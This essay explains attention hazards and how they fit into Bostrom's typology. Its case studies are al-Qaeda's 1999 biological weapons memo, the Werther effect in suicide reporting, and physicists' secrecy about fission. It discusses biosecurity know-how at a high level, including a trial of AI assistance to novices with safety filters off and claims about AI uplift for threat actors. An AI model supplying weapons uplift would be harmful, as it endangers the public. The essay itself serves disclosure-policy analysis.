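# Attention hazards: when pointing at a possibility is itself dangerous

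## What an attention hazard is and how it is supposed to work

An attention hazard is the risk someone adds by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. A warning, a ban or a press release can be enough, even if it doesn't explain how to carry anything out. The concept matters most in biosecurity (preventing the misuse of biology), computer security and artificial intelligence, because researchers in those fields regularly come across possibilities that could help an attacker and have to decide whether to mention them.

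The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogued the ways true information can do harm, and Bostrom's 2009 draft already defined an attention hazard. It is a type of information hazard, which is a risk that spreading true information, or the prospect of its spreading, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom excludes lies, honest mistakes and commands, so a dictator's order to invade is not an information hazard, even though it does harm.

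### Data, ideas and attention

A school vending machine might have a hidden service mode that gives a free snack to anyone who types the right three-digit code. A pupil who writes the code on the wall creates a data hazard, the risk that comes from spreading specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.

Suppose instead that the pupil keeps the code secret but uses it to get a free chocolate bar in front of friends. The friends don't learn any of the digits, but they now know that some code works and can start trying numbers. This is an idea hazard, the risk from spreading a general idea without the details. Bostrom includes cases where someone only demonstrates that a thing is possible. He writes that the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

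Now suppose that the manufacturer put the machine's manual, including the code, on its website years ago, and that no pupil has ever opened it. The head teacher pins up a notice forbidding pupils to read the manual. The notice doesn't contain the code and refers only to information that was already public, but by lunchtime half the school has looked up the manual. The head has created an attention hazard, and the example also illustrates Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression can backfire.

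Strictly, an attention hazard concerns information that is already "known", though discussions of disclosure often conflate it with an idea hazard. Bostrom puts the word in quotation marks because a fact can be in print for years without reaching anyone who would misuse it. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) describes a mild case. Some papers on a public preprint server contain sensitive information that anyone could in principle find, and researchers who study the exposure can make it much easier for others to find. One team therefore withheld its analysis code. Another did not notify the people affected, which may have limited further attention but also gave up whatever those people could have done to repair the damage. In biology, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately leaves one paragraph without citations, on the grounds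 that each link to a public hazard helps make dangerous technical details accessible to everyone.

Proof that something new can be done differs from an attention hazard because nobody could have looked it up before the demonstration. "It was already public" therefore answers the charge that something is an idea hazard, but not the charge that it is an attention hazard. A first demonstration also happens only once, whereas each new mention of an old danger can draw the attention of someone who missed the earlier ones.

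Announcing an AI capability can create either hazard or both, depending on what existed before and who hears about it. For example, a developer might announce a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, but withhold how it works. If no model had done this before, the announcement creates an idea hazard by showing rival developers that it is possible. It may also create an attention hazard by showing attackers that the slightly weaker models they already use are worth trying for the same purpose. If an equally good open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was already available, only the attention hazard remains.

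Details can then add to the danger. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about cooperation between the government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that such testing draws attention to those abilities. If the full testing methods leaked, they could also help malicious actors elicit the abilities from a model. Here the test result is the pointer, and the leaked method would be a data hazard.

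### Why notice alone should matter

Bostrom argues that there are so many ways to do harm that an adversary will struggle to find the one most likely to succeed, and anyone who singles out a few potent ones makes the search easier. In his example, if a country's public discussion of defence concentrates on viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. An attacker can gain more from the defenders' conclusions when the defenders are better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

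The vending machine makes the arithmetic easy. Let there be 999 possible codes, from 001 to 999, of which one works, and let a pupil try them in random order without repeating any. The right code is equally likely to turn up at any point in the sequence, so the average number of tries is the average of the numbers from 1 to 999:

(999 + 1) / 2 = 500

Now someone lets slip that the code begins with two zeros. Nine candidates remain, and the average number of tries falls to (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. The pupil still doesn't know the code, but the average search is now a hundred times shorter.

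That figure generously assumes that only one option works and that the pointer is right. If several options work, an unaided search ends sooner. With *k* working options among *N*, it takes (*N* + 1) / (*k* + 1) tries on average, so finding one of nine working codes among the 999 would take 100 tries, not 500. A pointer therefore saves less searching where there are many easy ways to do harm. If there is only an even chance that the nine candidates include the right code, a pupil who tries those nine first and then the other 990 needs about 255 tries on average, which is about half the unaided search instead of a hundredth of it.

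### What the search model leaves out

The arithmetic assumes a pupil who is already standing at the keypad, who can use the code on finding it, and who would not have found it soon anyway. Outside the school corridor all three are open questions. A rough expression for the extra harm that a pointer does has to include them:

extra attacks = *S* × *A* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

Here *S* is the number of people searching for a way to do harm, and *A* is the share of them who could carry out the option. *P*₀ is the chance that such a person finds the option unaided, and *P*₁ is the chance that they find it once someone has pointed it out. The part after *S* is close to what researchers call uplift, which is how much a tool or source of information raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

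Suppose twenty people are searching, one in ten could act on the answer, and each gives up after 50 tries. Without the pointer, each has a 50 in 999 chance of finding the answer, about 5%. With the pointer, each has only nine candidates to check and is certain to find it. The pointer therefore adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9 expected attacks. If nobody is searching, it adds none unless it prompts someone to start.

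Multiplying averages in this way can mislead badly, because the people who can carry out a difficult attack are often the people who can find it. Suppose that the two capable members of the group are also patient enough to try all 999 codes. They would have succeeded without the pointer, so it only helps them succeed sooner. It adds no attacks, because the other eighteen cannot use the answer.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that the risk of sharing a discovery depends on which bad actors might use it. If the worry is a few sophisticated adversaries, researchers can share easy discoveries widely, since those adversaries probably know them or will soon find them. Publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when the worry is a large number of unsophisticated adversaries, because many of them would never have found it alone. What attackers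 can do with a discovery also varies greatly by field. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. On this reasoning, drawing attention to a possibility should be most dangerous where attackers are many and unskilled and the attack is easy to carry out once somebody has thought of it.

The time saved also depends on how long the option takes to carry out. If each try takes a day and carrying out the option takes another ten years, the pointer cuts the whole project from about 4,150 days to 3,655, a saving of 12%. If carrying it out takes one day, the project shrinks from 501 days to six. Lewis and colleagues make a related point by comparing information to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most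 hazardous. Sometimes that piece is a laboratory skill that nobody has written down. If it is the idea itself, the pointer supplies most of what an attacker lacked.

The hardest of the three to settle is usually whether someone would have found the option independently. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Another group at the same institution replied that the result had been predictable. It may have been predictable to specialists in pox viruses, but that is little evidence of how soon anyone else would have thought of it. Lewis and colleagues still judge that the work gave motivated bad actors a large piece of the puzzle.

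Nobody can rerun history without the paper, but researchers can compare how an AI model searches with and without a guide who knows the answer. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) reports such a comparison, using models that are now long out of date, on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. When experts in the field questioned Claude Sonnet 3.5, it failed to identify or explain the catastrophic implications unless the person asking already knew of them. A weaker model, Haiku 3.5, failed even then. Sonnet evidently knew enough biology to follow the argument once someone steered it there, which fits the idea that a pointer can add something to existing knowledge. But a person who knows the answer asks better questions, even while feigning ignorance, as the expert tried to do with Haiku.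 Those questions may have given the models hints as well as directing their attention, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of pointing alone.

The search model also leaves out defenders, who search too and whose work the same pointer shortens. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, one that no existing antitoxin worked against, received permission to publish without its genetic sequence. This kept a data hazard out of the public domain, but it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacterium, their tests contradicted the finding that existing antitoxins were ineffective. Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

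### Three effects

People who say that an announcement "gave someone the idea" may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

An announcement may create interest where there was none, raising *S* in the expression above. Lewis and colleagues give Japan as an example. In their account, Japan learned from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and this inspired the Japanese programme that later used them in the Second World War. If that is right, it is an attention hazard in the strict sense, since the use of disease as a weapon was no secret. But the claim is about motive, and we cannot tell from one country's history what it would have done without the treaty. Good evidence of created interest would be a person or group that had no plans for biological weapons and began making them because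 of the publicity.

In Bostrom's mechanism, pointing out an option shortens the search for a way to do harm. This assumes that some people already want to do harm but have not settled on a method. Evidence for the mechanism would be that attackers who were spreading their effort widely turn to an option that somebody has just named, or that they reach it sooner than comparable attackers who had not heard it named.

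Proving feasibility encourages a searcher who doubts that there is anything to find. In the keypad example, suppose that each try costs a pupil a penny's worth of effort, that a working code is worth £20 in snacks, and that the pupil thinks there is a one in ten chance that any code works. Going through the codes is then worth £2 on average and costs about £9.50, so the pupil doesn't try. After watching a classmate get a free bar, the pupil expects £20 for about £5 of effort and starts typing. There are just as many codes to try as before, but the search is now worth making. Proof of feasibility can therefore matter even to an expert who needs no help with the details.

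Proof that something is possible is an idea hazard when the demonstration is new, and how much danger it adds depends on how much people doubted the possibility before. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find gaps in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It warns that showing in a laboratory that a gap could lead to a biological threat may increase the information hazard, compared with describing the possibility on paper. It therefore recommends taking only as many steps towards a real hazard as are needed to make the concern clear.

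One announcement can have all three effects on different people, so the choice of audience can matter as much as the wording. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in an online essay on biological information hazards that telling one key researcher about an idea sometimes brings almost all the benefit of sharing it, while avoiding most of the risk that it reaches a foolish or malicious person.

### Whose loss counts as a hazard

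An information hazard need not harm the public. Bostrom notes that a criminal faces one when the police might learn where he is, although everyone else may be glad of it. His typology includes competitiveness hazard, the risk that information strengthens a rival and so weakens its holder's position. The rival need not intend any harm. In Bostrom's example, a job applicant loses out to someone who knew more. He treats the theft or copying of a firm's intellectual property as a special case of competitiveness hazard, which he distinguishes from enemy hazard, where the party that gains strength is an actual or potential enemy.

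In Bostrom's vocabulary, a company can truthfully call a result an information hazard even if publishing it would only help a competitor catch up, which might benefit the company's customers. AI developers often face both this competitive risk and the risk of misuse, because an announcement that shows attackers what to try can also show rivals what to build. Readers can't tell from the term alone which risk a developer is worried about.

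The concept of an attention hazard does not indicate how large the risk is. Bostrom says he will not try to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and adds that those questions need answers before anyone can reach a considered position on policy. People who invoke the concept seldom repeat his one general judgement, that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist.

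*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, adopts Bostrom's definition but narrows it to hazards "of concern", which someone could use to cause serious and widespread harm with little or no modification. Research teams score the likelihood and severity of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores place the project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. An independent body can review the result. The scheme, which has not yet been peer reviewed, makes decisions easier to compare and challenge, but the likelihood scores rest on the teams' judgement rather than on any record of how often publicity has led to an attack.

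Specialists still disagree about whether current practice is too cautious or not cautious enough. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked biosecurity experts about this, among other things, in a set of interviews called *Anonymous answers*. The first expert thinks that the field underestimates bad actors, and also that people have to talk about the threats, if only to win resources for defence, but should hold back recipes and very specific ideas.

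## Whether publicity creates interest in doing harm: al-Qaeda's 1999 memo and studies of news coverage

Al-Qaeda is the standard example of publicity creating an interest in biological weapons. The evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in April 1999.

### The message of 15 April 1999

After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, who had died in a US air strike that November. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reproduce a long extract from al-Zawahiri's message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999.

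Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about the weapons. He told Atef that, for all their danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he wrote, by repeatedly expressing concern that the weapons were simple to make from easily obtained materials. He considered them as destructive as nuclear weapons and thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. Meanwhile, he attached a list of books and journal articles he had found through the book and suggested that Atef find someone to obtain them.

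This evidence is unusually direct because al-Zawahiri states the cause himself. The message was private, so he had no reason to mislead American officials. But he was recommending a project to a colleague, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for pursuing it. People can also be wrong about where their ideas came from.

Al-Qaeda may already have been interested in such weapons before the warnings. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 bin Laden declared that acquiring them was a religious duty. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg reviewed the programme in detail for the US Army War College, and *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) dates al-Qaeda's biological efforts from 1997 or 1998, at least several months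 before the message. So the organisation was probably already looking for some weapon of this class, and the warnings steered it towards a particular kind. That would be Bostrom's mechanism, in which a pointer shortens an existing search rather than creating a wish to do harm. But nobody has shown what the committee had considered before the warnings, so it remains possible that they created the interest.

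### Cohen's bag of sugar and the Tokyo attack

Al-Zawahiri didn't say which enemy statements he had in mind. Leitenberg connects the remark with a November 1997 appearance on national television by William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense. Cohen held a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

The Combating Terrorism Center, citing Leitenberg, says only that Cohen was "possibly" the source. It also repeats an allegation, also from Leitenberg, that a photograph of Cohen with the bag turned up in Afghanistan, so the two accounts don't corroborate each other. The date fits, but the content fits only partly, because Cohen demonstrated how small a quantity would be enough, while al-Zawahiri remembered repeated statements that the weapons were easy to make. Other official statements match that memory better.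 A 1997 report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board called chemical and biological agents relatively easy to obtain, and the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig wrote in the same period that the technology was readily available. There is no sign that al-Zawahiri read either of them, but the word "repeatedly" suggests that he had noticed general alarm rather than a single broadcast.

George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, says in his memoir that al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction began instead after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be right, because Tenet is describing the whole class of weapons and al-Zawahiri may have been describing when he and Atef began to take one kind seriously. The accounts could also describe the same chain of events, in which the Tokyo attack alarmed the Americans and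 their alarm then reached al-Qaeda. The foreword to Leitenberg's monograph lists the discovery that Aum had also tried to make biological weapons among the reasons American officials became preoccupied with them.

On Tenet's account, it would have made little difference if Cohen had said less, because no official could have kept the Tokyo attack out of the news. On al-Zawahiri's account, al-Qaeda might have delayed the programme or put the effort into something else if officials had said less.

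The officials were also wrong about how easy biological weapons would be to make. Leitenberg calls Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated. For a release more than twenty times as large, Leitenberg's own estimate ranges from no deaths to 95,000, depending on the weather, the quality of the material and many other factors. He argues that such inflated predictions were also counterproductive, because they "induced interest" among the wrong audiences. Only true information counts as an information hazard. Biological weapons did exist and could kill, but the claim that they were easy to make was false, and al-Zawahiri singled out that claim. A more accurate warning might have made the weapons much less attractive without anyone having to keep quiet.

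### What the interest produced

Al-Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Leitenberg thinks that they in fact first tried to make a chemical weapon, and reports that after several months al-Zawahiri considered the attempt a waste of effort and money.

For the biological work they found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani with a doctorate in microbiology. Rauf used his professional standing to visit a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain, and to gather material from scientific conferences. He sent back sketches of a laboratory and a list of equipment, and complained about money. He also admitted that he had obtained neither a disease-causing strain of anthrax nor vaccines to protect the staff. Leitenberg says Rauf wasn't willing to do the laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

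His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences, who came through an allied group in South-East Asia. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory in Kandahar before the invasion forced him out. He then went to Indonesia and sought help from an associate's relative who worked in microbiology at an institute there, but the relative refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001. Nobody has produced evidence that the group ever made a usable weapon. By February 2002 US forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan, and their commander reported no sign that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon at any of them.

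In their 2025 framework for disclosure decisions, Atanda and colleagues at RAND describe a more successful programme. They write that al-Zawahiri began it in 2001 and replicated methods from articles in *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They add that al-Qaeda, guided entirely by this open literature, built a rudimentary secure laboratory and began growing anthrax, though the planned attack never happened. They cite the episode as an example of how unrestricted publication can give malicious people a blueprint or a motive.

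The claim about a blueprint is hard to reconcile with al-Zawahiri's message. The three journals are the ones on his list of references, but he was asking Atef to find someone who could get the articles, which is far from replicating their methods. The group also paid a professional microbiologist to advise it, so it did not rely entirely on published literature. The date is wrong too, since 2001 was the year of Sufaat's work, two years after the programme started. Atanda and colleagues quote a phrase about al-Zawahiri's reading that appears word for word in the Combating Terrorism Center article, so they may have been summarising that article, whose account is much less dramatic than theirs.

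Others also thought that the work got further. The 9/11 Commission wrote that Sufaat spent months trying to cultivate anthrax. In March 2005 a presidential commission on US intelligence judged the programme more advanced than analysts had previously thought. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax, but admitted that the reports' reliability was in question. Leitenberg points out that if analysts had known next to nothing before the invasion, almost any discovery would have made the programme look more advanced than they had thought. The papers he could examine contain no sign that any cultures had been obtained, and he believes that the Kandahar laboratory was not yet working. Asked about the al-Qaeda findings, a member of the commission said that people should be at least as sceptical of them as of the pre-war claims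 about Iraq.

Leitenberg's version is the best documented of the three, and the West Point account agrees with it on the main points. If they are right, the warnings contributed to a small, poorly funded project that failed. But the war ended the project after only about two and a half years, so we can't tell from its failure what the group would have achieved by 2005.

### Whether skill is the real obstacle

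Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two scholars of biological weapons programmes, have argued that the main obstacle to making these weapons is hands-on skill, not awareness of them. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced laboratory worker does, and people learn this "tacit knowledge" through practice and from one another. A weapon also requires several kinds of expertise, so one talented person is rarely enough. Someone who has learned that biological weapons are possible, or has even collected the relevant papers, is therefore still far from having one.

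The history fits this well. Leitenberg lists five requirements for producing biological agents. The first is to obtain the right strain, and the other four all involve know-how. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment, legal protection as a religious organisation and four years, and still failed to produce an effective biological weapon. Iraq's state programme failed in the early 1970s and again between 1974 and 1978. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of specialists, had to give up some lines of research.

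An exception came in the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted professionally prepared anthrax spores to addresses in the United States. When Leitenberg was writing, people generally assumed that the sender came from inside the US government's biodefence programme. If so, the letters are weak evidence of what a group like al-Qaeda could do, but they show that some people already have the skill. Such people may lack only awareness and motive, so a warning that does nothing for a novice could still make an attack by them more likely.

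People who lack the skill can also hire someone who has it, and al-Zawahiri's first recommendation was to look for a specialist. His project stalled partly because Rauf couldn't get what he was sent for and a scientist in Indonesia said no. If either had been more useful, the same publicity would have led to a more dangerous programme. So the skill argument is a good reason to expect few attacks per warning, but it doesn't show that warnings attract nobody.

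It also assumes that the missing skill stays hard to get, and AI models might change that by coaching beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus, using a harmless one. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off (77 people). Participants knew the goal of each task but received no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

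The main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks. Four people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hurt, and the result is only weak evidence that it didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

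Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI would reduce a novice's chance of success at the low end of that range and seriously increase it at the high end.

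The trial gives the skill argument only mixed support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory work better by watching it than by reading about it. But novices did much better than expected on a task that specialists had thought would be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. On one of the hardest tasks, the models often gave wrong technical answers, so people lacked correct information, a problem that newer models may well reduce.

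The combined result for both groups may be the most useful one for understanding attention hazards. All 153 participants knew what they were supposed to produce and had a fully equipped laboratory, and nine of them (about 6%) completed the core tasks. Knowing the goal was clearly not enough for most participants, but some succeeded even though they had only two months. However, they didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

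The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In its June 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it neither updates nor contradicts the trial, because it concerns capable organisations rather than beginners. If the assessment is right, AI is already reducing the skill shortage for the groups most able to act on an idea, so pointing such a group towards a weapon would be more dangerous now than it was in 1999.

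### Measuring the effect of attention: news about suicide

Even if warnings do attract people to biological weapons, the effect would be hard to detect in the historical record because there are so few cases. Leitenberg counts two terrorist groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, as having made the most serious attempts. If publicity raised the number of such groups by 13%, the expected increase would be about 0.26 groups.

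Research on news coverage of suicide doesn't have this problem, because the deaths are numerous and public authorities record them. It is also a case of attention in the strict sense, since people already know that suicide exists. Researchers call a rise in suicides after media reports the Werther effect, named for the hero of a novel by Goethe whose death was said to have inspired imitators in the 1770s.

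Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined existing studies in a meta-analysis, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*. They included studies that compared suicides in a population before and after media reports, with a follow-up of no more than two months. Thirty-one studies qualified, and they based their main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

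After reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). For reporting on suicide in general, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found almost no change, with a rate ratio of 1.002 for each additional article.

That last figure, from the general studies, estimates the effect of one more article, usually over the next day or week, while the celebrity studies compare a period of coverage with a period before it. The figure therefore doesn't show that ordinary coverage is harmless. If the effect compounds, ten extra articles would raise suicides by about 2%, with a confidence interval from a 3% fall to an 8% rise. There were only five general studies, and they combined harmful and helpful articles.

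The same-method result resembles the pointer in the search model, since people in distress seem to turn to an option they have just heard named. That result alone might mean only that people who would have died anyway died in a different way. The rise in the total makes this less likely, at least within two months, but it doesn't prove that coverage creates a wish to die in people who had none. Coverage may act mainly on people already at risk, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a US survey in which 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year.

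Nobody can assign celebrity deaths at random, so all of this evidence is observational. Something else in the same weeks, such as a seasonal change or bad economic news, could account for part of a rise. The better studies adjust for time trends, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues state that they could not test causality. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished, which would make the 13% too high. Three of the studies concerned the same celebrity, and keeping only the best of them lowered the estimate to 10%.

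Reviewers who count studies instead of combining their numbers reach very different conclusions. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, read 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a real causal relationship. An earlier review of 55 studies found an apparent effect in only 36% of them, though Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues criticise its loose methods. Despite these doubts, a moderate effect after prominent celebrity deaths still seems likely, but the evidence doesn't seem strong enough to support a general rule that any mention is dangerous.

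The meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also excluded 19 studies of newly emerging methods, partly because so few people had used those methods before the coverage began. These studies are the closest parallel to an attention hazard, because the news reports pointed to an option that most people had never considered. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which detailed reports preceded a substantial rise in the use of a particular method, so the 30% figure may be too low for newly emerging methods.

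### Why the guidelines don't ask for silence

Some coverage appears to protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to take his own life until others talk him out of it. Scotti Requena and colleagues summarise studies in which stories about coping with and recovering from a crisis led to fewer suicides or less suicidal thinking. They also mention a song that had a US helpline's number as its title and substantially increased calls to the line. But *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), a review of 56 articles, found less research on protective effects than on harmful ones, and later reviewers still describe the Papageno effect more cautiously than the Werther effect.

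If some stories help, a ban on covering suicide would remove their benefit along with the harm. It would also be hard to enforce, since a celebrity's death is news and the guidelines are mostly voluntary. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention therefore advise journalists on how to report it. The first three of their 14 recommendations are to say where people can find help, give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and report how people cope. They also advise journalists to leave out the method and location, avoid sensational headlines and not give the story undue prominence.

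Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies of what happened after such guidelines came out. Articles became about a third more likely to follow the advice to leave out the method, and more likely to educate readers about prevention. The effect on deaths is much less certain. Only three studies counted suicides, and their combined estimate is a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest reduction was in Austria, where it was clearest in regions whose newspapers had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. The team, several of whom had carried out studies included in the review, concludes that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That is plausible, but three studies are too few to establish it.

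Officials have a similar choice in how they warn the public about weapons. Cohen could have asked for money for vaccines and disease surveillance without the bag of sugar, and other officials could have said that terrorists who tried to make biological weapons had so far failed. Congress would still have heard the case for defence, and al-Zawahiri would have had less reason to think that the weapons were easy to make.

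## Physicists' silence about nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

People who worry that a warning will interest the wrong audience can also publish nothing. A few physicists tried this in 1939, after realising that a newly discovered reaction in uranium might make a bomb possible. By 1940 they had persuaded almost everyone in American nuclear physics to join them, but in 1942 a young Soviet physicist noticed that the papers had stopped.

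### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

In December 1938 scientists in Germany found that a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split a uranium nucleus. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons, these can split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews.

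Szilard, by then in New York, raised the matter with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down such a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose group in Paris he believed to be working on fission too. He later recalled, in *The Intellectual Migration*, telling Joliot that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. The letter, as Weart summarises it, was more tentative. In it Szilard wrote that scientists might have to take steps against publication, and promised to cable if they agreed on any.

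When no cable came for weeks, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's and Szilard's teams had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy, but German troops had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the Columbia papers.

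On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

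Joliot refused a week later. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Weart adds that a news release had wrongly suggested the Washington group had already announced the French result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, reproduced by Atomic Archive, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. On either account, Joliot thought the Americans had already broken the silence they were asking for.

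The French team published again on 22 April, estimating that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The case shows how proof that something is feasible can encourage people who already have the skill to act on it. But physicists at Columbia had similar results ready to print, so the secret would have lasted only if everyone had kept silent.

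### How the Americans stopped publishing

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and fission papers continued to appear in its journals almost as before, but Szilard could withhold his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper in which he argued that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked that it not be printed. The editor, John Tate (1940), acknowledged it on 14 February.

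Szilard also wanted the government to organise secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists extra because they needed publications to build their reputations. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing. In April an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission. This was plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process. According to Weart, they had not seen the connection with fission. A voluntary system has trouble when authors don't know that their result is dangerous.

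Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee passed those it thought harmless and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart dates the plan to about the beginning of June, while the Smyth Report dates it to a meeting in April. By the summer the system covered American fission research, although no law required it and the United States would not enter the war for another year and a half.

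### Whether silence about graphite misled Germany

The most famous result that the Americans withheld was carbon's absorption cross section, a measure of how readily its nuclei absorb neutrons, given here in millibarns. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, so a good moderator has a low absorption cross section. The main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

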